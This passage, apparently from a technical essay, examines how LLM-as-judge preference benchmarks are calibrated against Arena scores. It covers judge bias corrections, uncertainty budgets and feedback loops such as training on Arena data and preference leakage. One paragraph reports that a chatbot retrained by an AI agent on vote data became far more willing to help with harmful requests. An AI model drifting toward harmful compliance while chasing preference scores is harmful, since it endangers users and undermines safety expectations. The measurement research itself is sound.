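Suppose the judge's error rates differ between models. A second model has the same true win rate as the first, 70 per cent, but its bad answers are more fluent and the judge catches fewer of them, so q0 is 0.6 instead of 0.7. The judge gives this model a win rate of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68, three points more than the first. Correcting this with the first model's error rates gives (0.68 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.5 = 0.76, which doubles the false gap between the models from 3 points to 6. Correcting it with the second model's own error rates gives the true win rate, (0.68 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.4 = 0.70.

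The doubling follows from the formula. When two models share one calibration, q0 cancels out of the difference between them, leaving

corrected gap = raw gap / J

For any judge better than chance, a shared correction therefore widens the gap between two models and never changes which one is ahead. If the judge ranks them in the wrong order, the correction makes the mistake look larger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that any method that shares a calibration and recovers the true gap when the error rates match must scale the observed gap by 1/J. Prediction-powered inference, adapted to share labels in this way, becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction.

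Landesberg and Narayan's results fit this pattern. Raw judge scores ordered 90.9 per cent of configuration pairs correctly, and a shared calibration curve raised this only to 91.8 per cent. Adding answer length to the calibration raised it to 94.4 per cent, presumably because length accounts for some of the judge's unequal treatment of the configurations.

### A correction that made the result worse

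Fiedler tested shared calibration on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions and explained their reasoning. A judge saw the reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler knew both models' true accuracy from the benchmark's answer key, so he could measure each method's error.

Calibration used a third of the questions. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma a new one. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

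| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.003 |
| Raw judge | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own labels | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, each model's own labels | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) |

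In biology, Gemma was about 5 points better than Qwen. The judge's raw scores put Gemma 13 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval well below zero. The judge had accepted 99 per cent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 per cent of Gemma's. The shared correction divided the raw gap of −0.127 by the judge's J for Qwen, 0.38, which gives the −0.33 in the table.

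Giving each model its own Rogan–Gladen correction removed the false certainty, but the result was useless. Gemma's J was only 0.09, so the correction multiplied every error by more than ten.

Prediction-powered inference put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 5, and its interval narrowly missed the true value. With twice as many labels, it still gave +0.142. With another judge, Gemma 4 31B, it gave +0.137, while the shared correction gave −0.218. The overestimates may be similar because they all used the same random split of the questions. If Gemma happened to do unusually well on the calibration questions, every prediction-powered estimate would have been too high.

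In mathematics the two models were practically tied, and the judge's J differed less between them (0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen). The shared correction still widened a false gap from 5 points to 9.

Fiedler also reports results for law and engineering, which makes eight combinations of subject and judge. The interval from the shared correction contained the true difference in two of them, no more often than the raw judge's interval did. With the same total number of labels, the interval from tuned prediction-powered inference contained it in seven. In law, Mistral Large estimated the two models' accuracy at 72 and 70 per cent, when the true figures were 33 and 31. The errors happened to cancel, so the raw difference was almost exactly right. A correct difference between two models is therefore weak evidence that the judge measured either model's accuracy well.

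The experiment used exam questions with known answers, so it doesn't show how much q1 and q0 vary between models when people vote on open-ended answers. They may well vary, because training methods often change the length and style of a model's answers, and a judge may be sensitive to both, as AlpacaEval's was to length.

### Checking a calibration before reusing it

Fiedler recommends publishing q1, q0 and J for each model, along with the difference in J between the models (ΔJ) and its interval. If the interval excludes zero, the models should not share a calibration. But an interval that includes zero doesn't show that sharing is safe. In the mathematics test, the interval was −0.253 to +0.016, and the shared correction still failed.

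Laboratory medicine sets a stricter test. The assessor decides in advance how much bias is tolerable, then estimates the bias and its uncertainty. A material passes if the whole uncertainty interval lies within the limits, fails if the whole interval lies outside them, and is otherwise inconclusive. Most of the results Linsinger and colleagues reported were inconclusive, although few showed a significant bias. Under this rule, a research group with too few labels could not claim a pass just because it saw no problem.

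Landesberg and Narayan propose collecting 50 to 200 trusted labels for each new model or configuration and testing whether the average error of the corrected scores is zero. If it isn't, the evaluator recalibrates or doesn't publish a score. In their experiment, the test flagged a configuration designed to give unhelpful answers, whose corrected score was 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Three others passed, but all three were Llama models like the one used for calibration, and two were the same model with a different random seed or prompt. The experiment shows that the test can detect an error that large, but not that it would detect one of a few hundredths.

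Detecting such a shift takes many labels when the judge is weak. For the example judge, a group would need about 1,700 human labels of the new model's answers to estimate the shared correction's average error to within ±4 points. It could measure the new model's win rate to the same margin with about 500 human labels and no judge. If the judge were right 95 per cent of the time on both wins and losses, the check would take only about 140 labels. Reuse therefore makes most sense when the judge is very accurate, or when one check can serve many later evaluations of the same model.

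Lee and colleagues suggest estimating q1 and q0 separately for groups of answers, such as short and long ones, correcting each group's result, and then averaging. The calibration could then transfer between a terse model and a wordy one. This helps only with features someone thought to measure, and each additional group needs its own labels.

Developers release new versions of a model every few months, and a group using a judge has to decide what to check each version against. Producers of reference materials face the same choice when they replace a batch. In *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch of a secondary calibrator*, Deprez, Johansen and colleagues (2025) warn that a new batch may behave differently even if the producer makes it in the same way. They recommend comparing every new batch with the original one that passed a full assessment, rather than only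 with its predecessor, because small biases that are acceptable in each comparison can add up over several batches. They also recommend including at least three samples representative of real patients, in case the original has deteriorated or the instruments have changed. For a judge, this would mean keeping the original labelled answers, running the judge on them again each time, and having people label some of the newest model's answers as well.

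## An uncertainty budget for the whole chain

When a research group converts a new model's win rate to Arena points, the result contains errors from the votes, the fitted curve, the prompts and the judge. An uncertainty budget lists the size of each error and shows how they combine. The group can use it to report a realistic margin of error and decide which errors are worth spending money to reduce.

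Published margins of error cover much less than this. Messing (2026) reviewed 13 widely used benchmarks and annotation studies in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The margins for Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval covered only the sampling of test prompts, and none of the 13 included the choice of judge or the wording of its instructions.

### How uncertainties combine

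The standard rule comes from JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), better known as the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement, or GUM. (JCGM (2023) introduces a newer series of guides but still refers to the 2008 text for this rule.) Suppose a result y depends on several inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, each with a standard uncertainty u(xᵢ). The combined variance of y is

u²(y) = Σ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢcⱼ u(xᵢ, xⱼ)

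where the second sum includes each pair of inputs once. The sensitivity cᵢ is the change in y for a small change in xᵢ. The covariance u(xᵢ, xⱼ) measures how far the errors in two inputs move together, and equals their correlation times their two standard uncertainties.

Multiplying each error by its sensitivity puts them all in the same unit. Arena-Hard seemed to make gaps between models look two and a half times as large as they are on Arena. For a benchmark that does this, an error of one percentage point in the win rate changes the converted score by 2.8 Arena points for a model that wins half its comparisons and by 7.7 points for one that wins 90 per cent. The multiplication treats the conversion curve as a straight line over the range of the error, so it becomes less accurate at extreme win rates.

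Because the rule adds squares, large components dominate. Independent uncertainties of 10 and 1 combine to 10.05, so eliminating the smaller one barely reduces the total.

The covariance terms matter when several inputs share an error. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors connected in series, all calibrated against one standard with an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms. If the errors were independent, the total resistance would have an uncertainty of 0.32 ohms. But all ten resistors share the standard's error, so the correct uncertainty is 1 ohm.

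Averaging arena scores reduces only their independent errors. If 20 calibration models each have an independent error of 2.5 points, the error in their average score is about 0.6 points. But if the same unusual group of voters shifted all 20 scores together, the error in the average is still 2.5 points.

Shared errors can also help. If a set of prompts happens to suit the baseline model, every other model's win rate falls, including the calibration models'. The curve is fitted to these lower win rates, so a new model tested on the same prompts gets roughly the right converted score.

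### What more data can reduce

To find out where the variation in verdicts comes from, Messing had three LLM judges decide whether each of 141 chatbot answers was safe. Each judge assessed every answer eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words), for a total of 50,760 calls.

The judges disagreed much more about which answers were unsafe than about how many were. Differences between judges over particular answers accounted for 43.9 per cent of the variance. General differences between answers accounted for 18 per cent, and 28 per cent was left over, including random variation between repeats. The wording of the instructions and the temperature each contributed less than 5 per cent.

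With N answers, V wordings, M judges and R repeats, and leaving out some smaller terms, the variance of the average score is

u² = σ²_answer/N + σ²_wording/V + σ²_answer×judge/(N × M) + σ²_rest/(N × V × M × R)

Collecting more answers shrinks every term except the one for wording, which stays the same until someone tries other wordings. The formula has no term for a judge's overall leniency, because Messing treats the choice of judge as a fixed decision. Collecting more answers doesn't correct a judge that is too lenient on average.

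For this experiment, Messing calculates that doubling the number of answers would cut the variance by 38.7 per cent. Using one judge instead of three would raise the variance by 106 per cent, widening the margin by about 44 per cent. Five extra repeats would cut the variance by less than 0.1 per cent.

On the safety data, nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the target value 80 per cent of the time when they left out variation due to judges and wordings, and 93 per cent of the time when they included it. When judges rated political ideology, the figures were 49 and 93 per cent.

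The exact shares probably don't transfer to preference benchmarks. The judges called 94 per cent of the answers safe, and measuring variance on a log-odds scale raises the 43.9 per cent share to 87 per cent. A language model wrote the alternative wordings, so they may be more alike than wordings from different researchers. The judge's importance seems more robust, because the share from disagreement over particular answers rose to 60.6 per cent when Messing used three leading models as judges.

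How much the choice of prompts matters also depends on what the group wants to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions of that kind that the benchmark could have contained.

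NIST's *New Report* summarizes a study that tested 22 models on three benchmarks. The intervals are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, because another selection of questions would have given a somewhat different score. According to the summary, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If a research group claims only that its model won 34 per cent of comparisons on 400 particular prompts, the selection of prompts adds no uncertainty. It does add uncertainty to a converted Arena score, which is a prediction about prompts that other people will type.

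NIST also compares two tasks that need different kinds of extra data: word problems about small tables and logic questions about whether an argument is valid. A set of models scored about 83 per cent on both. On the table task, results for any one question were more consistent, but scores varied more between questions. An evaluator would therefore gain relatively more from adding new questions on the table task and from repeating the same questions on the logic task.

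### Preferences between identical answers

A camera sensor produces a small signal even with the lens cap on, which engineers call dark current. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested for something similar by giving judges pairs of answers that were both empty, both only spaces, or identical, so that neither was better. The judges could declare a tie, but Llama-3.1-8B preferred one of the two answers in 67 per cent of 120 calls. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B never did, though 120 calls can't rule out a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

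The researchers also wrote 60 pairs of answers that covered the same checklist items in different words, and showed each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Calls with a preference | Pairs where it chose the same position twice | Pairs where it chose the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.2% | 53.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.8% | 8.3% | 0% |

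If a judge always chooses the first answer, judging each pair in both orders gives each answer one win. Arena-Hard does this, which cancels the bias, but such a pair gives no information about which answer is better. Qwen2.5-14B also preferred one wording over another in 45 per cent of pairs, and reversing the order does not cancel that preference. If a new model writes in the style the judge prefers, its win rate rises even though its answers contain nothing more. Usami and colleagues note that style may be a legitimate part of quality in some uses, but their checklist did not include it.

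Instructing Qwen2.5-32B to declare a tie whenever answers differed only in wording or style eliminated its false preferences. But when one answer covered one more item than the other, the judge identified the more complete answer only 50 per cent of the time, down from 94 per cent, and called the rest ties. The new instructions made the judge more cautious but no better at detecting small differences.

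The test requires few resources, but nobody can convert a dark-current rate directly into Arena points, because a calibration curve absorbs any effect that is the same for every model. The remaining error depends on how much the judge's treatment of style varies between models. This study used three judges and artificial checklists, so it cannot establish that variation.

### Sending the same request twice

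A judge might also give different verdicts on the same answers in repeated tests. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent a judge 100 requests, each asking it to rank ten solutions to an arithmetic problem. At least a day later, they sent the same requests to the same model name. Before collecting the data, they had set a pass mark of 99 per cent matching rankings, but only 78 per cent matched. The model information returned by the provider had not changed.

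The delay between requests did not cause the disagreement. When the researchers sent the requests five times a day on two days, median agreement was 80.5 per cent within a day and 80.0 per cent between days. In a second round over five days, it was 81.5 per cent within a day and 81.0 per cent between days. Judges from four providers had median agreement between 74 and 88 per cent.

A likely explanation is that providers process many customers' requests together, and batch size slightly changes the arithmetic inside the model. Zhu and Zhang also ran a judge on their own server with software designed to prevent this. Excluding malformed replies, 98.7 per cent of rankings matched when the server was quiet and 89.3 per cent when it was busy. Heavy load can therefore cause about as much instability as they saw from providers, though they don't claim it explains the providers' results.

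A preference benchmark should be much more repeatable than these figures suggest, because it uses verdicts on pairs. In a ranking of ten solutions, a swap between two neighbours counts as a complete failure. When Zhu and Zhang compared the solutions two at a time, 98.6 per cent of the 4,500 pairs were in the same order on both days. However, open-ended answers of similar quality might produce more reversals than arithmetic does.

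Repeating a judgement several times and combining the results also helps by making the judge more consistent, though not necessarily right more often. In a simulation based on their data, Zhu and Zhang found that two rankings, each combined from five calls, would be identical 98 per cent of the time.

### Replacing the judge

Developers retire models, so a benchmark that lasts for years will need a new judge. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared eight judges on four sets of human judgements. Four of the judges were Qwen3 models of increasing size, and the other four were successive releases of MiniMax's M2.

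On 1,997 Arena votes, accuracy rose from 62.5 per cent with the smallest Qwen3 model to 68.8 per cent with the largest. On the PandaLM dataset, it fell from 77.9 to 76.9 per cent. After correction for the number of tests, only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next one was significant, and only on two of the four datasets. No MiniMax release differed significantly from the one before.

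Two judges with similar accuracy may not be interchangeable, because they may make their mistakes on different models. In the first Arena-Hard results, changing the judge moved two models' win rates by more than 15 percentage points. Because a more generous judge raises most models' win rates, recalibrating would correct much of such a shift, though perhaps not all of it.

Better judges were also less sensitive to the order of the answers. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, reversing the order changed 32 per cent of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and 14.7 per cent of the newest MiniMax model's.

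Asking the same judge several times barely improved its accuracy. With the smallest Qwen3 model, a majority of five verdicts was right 48.2 per cent of the time on LLMBar, compared with 46.3 per cent for a single verdict. The propagation law explains why. If K verdicts have the same uncertainty u and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the uncertainty of their average is

u × √((1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K)

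Yang and colleagues estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated Qwen3 verdicts. At 0.95, five verdicts reduce the uncertainty by 2 per cent, and an unlimited number would reduce it by only 2.5 per cent. MiniMax judges had correlations of about 0.7, and at that level five verdicts reduce the uncertainty by 13 per cent. Mixing judges also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent, so judges from different companies appear to share some mistakes.

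### A worked budget

A hypothetical benchmark has 400 prompts and exaggerates gaps between models by a factor of 2.5. A new model wins about half its comparisons with the baseline, and its builders convert the win rate to an Arena score. The values below are illustrative, and no benchmark appears to publish a complete set of measured values. All are already in Arena points, and the calculation treats the six errors as independent.

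| Source of uncertainty | Standard uncertainty | Variance | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference values (Arena scores) | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.3% |
| Calibration fit | 8 | 64 | 13.3% |
| Judge repeatability | 6 | 36 | 7.5% |
| Prompt sample | 7 | 49 | 10.2% |
| Judge replacement | 10 | 100 | 20.8% |
| Model-specific judge bias | 15 | 225 | 46.9% |
| **Combined** | **21.9** | **480.25** | **100%** |

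The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 × 21.9, or about ±43 points. If the converted score is 1500, the model's actual Arena score could plausibly be from 1457 to 1543. The top ten models in Arena's September 2026 ranking were within 15 points of one another, so this benchmark could not show whether the model belonged in that group or where it ranked within it.

Removing all the uncertainty in the reference values would lower the combined uncertainty only from 21.9 to 21.8, so collecting a hundred times as many Arena votes would barely reduce the uncertainty of the converted score. Doubling the number of prompts would lower the combined uncertainty to 21.3, and eliminating model-specific judge bias would lower it to 16.0.

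Builders could replace most of the illustrative values with measurements.

**Reference values.** Arena publishes a margin for each score, and a margin of ±5 points corresponds to a standard uncertainty of about 2.5 points. The budget uses the full 2.5 points because it makes the most pessimistic assumption, that all the calibration models share the same error.

**Calibration fit.** The fitted line has its own uncertainty, which any regression program will calculate. DR-Arena's six agents scatter around their line by about 21 points, so at their average score the line has an uncertainty of 21/√6, or 8.6 points.

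**Prompt sample.** The standard uncertainty of a 50 per cent win rate on 400 prompts is 0.5/√400, or 2.5 percentage points. At 2.8 Arena points per percentage point, this is 7 Arena points.

**Judge repeatability.** Builders can measure this by rerunning the whole benchmark on several days and recording how much the win rate moves. If 1.4 per cent of verdicts changed independently between runs, as Zhu and Zhang's figure for pairs suggests, the resulting uncertainty would be only about 1 Arena point. Random changes in individual verdicts already contribute to the variation between prompts, and JCGM warns against counting an effect twice. This row should therefore cover only shifts that affect a whole run, and 6 points may well be too much for those.

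**Judge replacement.** The choice of judge adds uncertainty to a predicted Arena score, even when the paper names the judge, because another reasonable choice would have produced a different prediction. Builders can estimate this component by running the benchmark with several comparable judges, recalibrating it for each one, and taking the standard deviation of the new model's converted scores.

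**Model-specific judge bias.** To avoid double counting, this row covers only the bias that comparable judges share. Without human labels for the new model, the size of this bias is partly a matter of opinion. JCGM allows evaluators to use experience and other information when they have no repeated observations. If they know only that an error lies between −a and +a, its standard uncertainty is a/√3, so a range of ±26 points gives a standard uncertainty of 15 points.

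A single estimate from human labels could replace the last two rows, since the labels can be used to measure this judge's errors on this model directly. With 200 labels, the average error of a judge like the one in the earlier worked example would have an uncertainty of about 3.4 percentage points, or 9.4 Arena points. This would lower the combined uncertainty to 15.6 Arena points, provided the group also knows the judge's usual error on the calibration models.

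Builders can check the budget as a whole by comparing it with the scatter of the calibration models around the fitted line. Without the line's own uncertainty, the illustrative values give an expected scatter of 20.4 points. DR-Arena's observed scatter is 21 points, but the match is a coincidence, because the illustrative values describe a different kind of benchmark and six agents give only a rough estimate of scatter. If the observed scatter were 40 points, the budget would be missing something important.

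The budget also excludes definitional uncertainty, such as whether a longer answer deserves credit for its length. Its margin of ±43 points therefore applies only to a prediction of the model's Arena score, and a claim about how well the model serves people's interests would need a wider one. JCGM describes a similar choice for a voltage standard. The standard's uncertainty was 20 times smaller when a laboratory stated its value relative to an agreed constant than when it stated the value in volts, though both statements were correct.

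### When errors cancel in a comparison

Most papers on alignment methods compare two models and have less interest in either model's absolute score. If both scores have the same uncertainty u from some source, and the two errors have a correlation of r, the propagation law gives the variance of the difference as

2u²(1 − r)

An error that affects both scores equally disappears. Independent errors make the difference less certain than either score, by a factor of √2.

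The next table applies this to the worked budget, assuming that errors in the reference values and the fitted line are fully shared, repeatability errors are independent, and prompt-sample errors have a correlation of 0.5. For two unrelated models, the assumed correlation is 0.5 for judge replacement and 0 for model-specific bias. For two versions of one model, it is 0.9 for both.

| Source of uncertainty | Two unrelated models | Two versions of one model |
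|---|---|---|
| Reference values | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration fit | 0 | 0 |
| Judge repeatability | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Prompt sample | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Judge replacement | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| Model-specific judge bias | 21.2 | 6.7 |
| **Uncertainty of the difference** | **25.9** | **13.6** |

A line that is 8 points too high raises both models' scores equally, so the error cancels in the gap between them. An error in its slope does not cancel completely, but a slope that is 10 per cent too steep adds only about 1 point to a gap of 13. The two models also answer the same prompts, so an unusually hard set tends to lower both scores. Messing points out that the effect of the wording of the judge's instructions also cancels if it shifts all scores equally.

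Model-specific bias is the part of the judge's error that the two models don't share. For unrelated models, it makes the difference between their scores less certain than either score. Two versions of one model probably have similar styles, in which case much of the judge's bias cancels.

An improvement in win rate from 30 to 34 per cent on this benchmark corresponds to about 13 Arena points. The margin for two versions of one model is ±27 points, so such a gain is weak evidence that Arena's voters would prefer the new version. The assumed correlation of 0.9 may be too high, since training on preferences often changes how long and how agreeable a model's answers are. If the correlation for model-specific bias were 0.5, the margin would rise to about ±37 points.

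### Correcting a bias or counting it

A metrologist might object that bias doesn't belong in the budget. If a scale reads two grams too high, the owner should subtract two grams from each reading and leave the margin of uncertainty unchanged. Widening the margin would leave the estimate two grams too high and include values that the owner has good reason to reject. JCGM likewise assumes that people correct a result for every significant bias they recognise before stating its uncertainty.

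A group that can estimate the size of a bias should correct the score for it and include the uncertainty of the correction in the budget. For example, if it has evidence that the judge overrates its model's style by 0 to 20 Arena points, it should subtract 10 points from the score and enter 10/√3, or 5.8 points, as the uncertainty of the correction.

When nobody has labelled a new model's outputs, the group usually doesn't know whether the judge scores them too generously or too harshly. The best available correction is then zero, and the budget has to include the uncertainty in that correction. Leaving the row out assumes that the judge has no bias on this model, which is a stronger assumption than a bias somewhere within ±26 points.

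The objection still matters for repeated tests. Adding a bias to the budget as a variance can make it seem that the bias will average out. If a group tests ten models and averages their scores, independent biases of 15 points would shrink to 4.7, but a bias that all ten models share would stay at 15. The calibration line can cause the same problem. Its error depends partly on which calibration models the builders happen to choose, but everyone who later uses the published line inherits the same error.

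A range based on judgement is also easy to make too narrow, particularly for a group that wants its improvement to look significant. The group should therefore explain where the range came from, ideally by citing the judge's errors on other models whose outputs people have labelled. The little evidence available suggests that 15 points is not excessive. For two unrelated models, it implies a standard uncertainty of about 7.6 percentage points in the difference between their win rates. In Fiedler's biology test, which used exam questions instead of preferences, the judge got the difference between two models wrong by 17.5 points.

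## When the standard and the measured models share a source

Suppose a grocer makes a 5-pound test weight by filing down a lump of brass until the shop scale reads exactly 5. The scale will pass every test with that weight, however wrong it is. A traceability chain avoids this by running in one direction, from a reference that nobody adjusted to suit the instrument. In preference measurement, the models, judges, prompts and votes influence one another in at least four loops:

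1. Developers train models on prompts and votes from Arena, and Arena's voters then rank those models.
2. Builders take a benchmark's prompts from Arena and then validate the benchmark against Arena scores.
3. Developers train a model on answers that a stronger model wrote, and the stronger model or a close relative later serves as the judge.
4. Developers train a reward model to predict people's votes and use it to train a chatbot. People get used to the chatbot's answers and then cast the votes that train the next reward model.

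An uncertainty budget is little help when the votes and the judge share an error. Builders check the budget against the scatter of models around the calibration line, and a shared error produces no scatter.

### Two instruments with the same bias

Let T be the quality that a benchmark is supposed to measure, R a model's Arena score and J the judge's score, all on one scale. Suppose both scores contain the same bias B, such as a taste for confident answers, plus independent noise:

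R = T + B + e₁

J = T + B + e₂

If σ_T², σ_B² and σ_e² are the variances of T, B and the noise across models, and none of these is related to the others, then

corr(R, J) = (σ_T² + σ_B²) / (σ_T² + σ_B² + σ_e²)

corr(J, T) = σ_T / √(σ_T² + σ_B² + σ_e²)

If T and B each have variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.1, the judge's correlation with Arena is 2/2.1, or 0.95, but its correlation with the target is only 1/√2.1, or 0.69. If the scores are also normally distributed, the judge and Arena rank about 90 per cent of model pairs in the same order, but the judge ranks only 74 per cent correctly.

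Suppose the builders try a judge with the same noise and no bias. This judge correlates at 0.95 with the target but only 0.66 with Arena. The builders can't observe the target, so they would reject the better judge.

Optimisation can make this worse. If some developers train hard for the bias and others don't, its variance across models might rise from 1 to 4. The judge's correlation with Arena would then rise to 0.98, while its correlation with the target would fall to 0.44. The damage depends on how much the bias differs between models, since a bias of equal size in every model would not affect the ranking.

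These variances are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real ones for Arena. The available experiments show how strongly each loop operates but not how much error it causes.

### Training on Arena data

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only the share of the training data that came from Arena battles. The rest was instruction-following, multilingual, mathematics and code data. GPT-4o then judged each version's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

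| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to prompts like Arena's. They regard the gains as a lower bound because they trained only one model per mixture and tuned nothing.

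The MMLU result is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks. A model can get better at explaining code or drafting letters without learning new facts, and a multiple-choice test would miss the improvement. Human ratings of answers to open-ended prompts from outside Arena would have been more informative.

Arena objected that the experiment used a fixed set of 500 prompts and an LLM judge, with no human votes, so it doesn't show that training on Arena data raises a model's score on Arena. This is correct, but the result is still a problem for anyone who uses Arena-Hard as a substitute for Arena. If the gain carries over to human votes, developers with more Arena data can raise their Arena scores by training on it. If it doesn't, Arena-Hard's calibration against Arena fails for models trained on such data.

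Arena's main protection is its steady supply of new prompts, but many prompts repeat earlier ones. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere's models received from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. About 20 per cent were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3 per cent of December's prompts reappeared word for word in January. Arena thins out very common prompts, which should reduce the effect of this repetition on scores. Even without exact repeats, a developer can learn from last month's prompts, and some developers see far more of them than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data.

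Benchmarks that take their prompts from Arena also inherit its gaps. Singh and colleagues cite a count that found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* in one release of 33,000 Arena conversations, but none that mentioned Chaucer. If a model is bad at medieval literature, Arena and a benchmark built from its prompts will agree, but neither is likely to reveal the weakness.

*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) defends training on Arena data. It argues that training on the same kind of task as the test can be a legitimate way to improve a model, particularly if the aim is to match human preferences, although training on the test's actual questions is cheating. On this view, the unfairness comes from unequal access to Arena's data, and Arena should release all of it.

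The shared-bias model supports part of this argument. If every developer trained on the same data to the same extent, the bias would be about equal across new models and would mostly cancel out in comparisons between them. It would remain in comparisons with older models that trained on less of the data, so progress over time would look too large even if each month's ranking were fair. Dominguez-Olmedo accepts that a high score means only that Arena's community likes the model, which is the narrow measurand.

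### Retraining a model on its own votes

In the autumn of 2026, Huang, Wang and colleagues gave ten AI agents the same pretrained NVIDIA base model and had each turn it into a chatbot (*RSI Arena*, 2026). People at a conference and online compared the chatbots blind. Each agent then received the conversations and votes involving its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it, after which people voted again. NVIDIA's own chatbot, built from the same base model, took part unchanged in both rounds as a fixed reference.

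After adjustment for length and formatting, eight of the ten chatbots moved closer to the reference. The median gain across all ten was 28 points on an Arena-like scale. Their scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, code and other skills hardly changed. The correlation between a chatbot's change in human rating and its change on these tests was −0.19. With only ten chatbots, the 95 per cent interval is about −0.73 to 0.50, so the data don't rule out a moderate link in either direction.

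The chatbot that gained the most went from 207 points behind the reference to 35 behind, while its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. Sixty-one tokens is about three sentences, so people may have had good reason to want longer answers. Another chatbot became much more willing to help with harmful requests, and its score on the StrongREJECT test rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The agents' instructions had not mentioned safety.

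The experiment had no control group of agents that trained for three more days without the votes, so some of the gain may come from the extra training time. It still shows that preference scores can rise over one iteration of the loop while other measures stay the same or get worse.

The loop may also change the voters. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both years, the share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

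This pattern fits the idea that people judge a model against the best AI they have used. It doesn't show that Arena itself raised their standards, since most voters presumably used AI elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in one battle did not make people judge more harshly in the next.

Preferences between the two models were much more stable. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend during 2024, which is some evidence that voters were not gradually coming to prefer one style of answer. Changes in opposite directions could still cancel out in an average over many pairs.

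Harsher voting can still affect scores slightly. Huang, Wang and colleagues, who fitted their ratings as Arena does, counted "both are bad" as half a win for each side. Chen and colleagues found that the additional "both are bad" votes replaced decisive ones. If a model wins 65 per cent of decisive votes, a rise in "both are bad" votes from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent lowers its win rate by about 1.2 percentage points and its lead by about 8 Arena points, even though neither model has changed.

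The drift was similar for all models, so Chen and colleagues could estimate it from other unchanged pairs judged in the same month and subtract it. This correction reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points.

### Judges that grade their own students

Developers often train small models on answers written by larger ones, because human-written answers are expensive. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when the model that wrote the training answers also judges the trained model. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged head-to-head comparisons between the trained models on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

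Their leakage score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge with the average of its win rates under its own teacher and the rival's teacher. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6 per cent. If a student's average win rate is 50 per cent, it wins about 62 per cent of the time under its own teacher and 38 per cent under the other. That difference is about six times the four-point improvement a paper might report for a new training method.

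The score varied with the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data:

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Training data written by a student of the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score also depended on the training method. It fell to 5.2 per cent when the large models only chose between pairs of answers and the students learned from those choices through direct preference optimisation. Many alignment methods work this way, so the bias in their published win rates may be closer to 5.2 per cent than to 23.6.

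The score was close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. This may be because neither judge favoured its own student, or because the two judges have similar preferences and both overrated both students. The score can't distinguish these cases because it measures only the difference between the judges.

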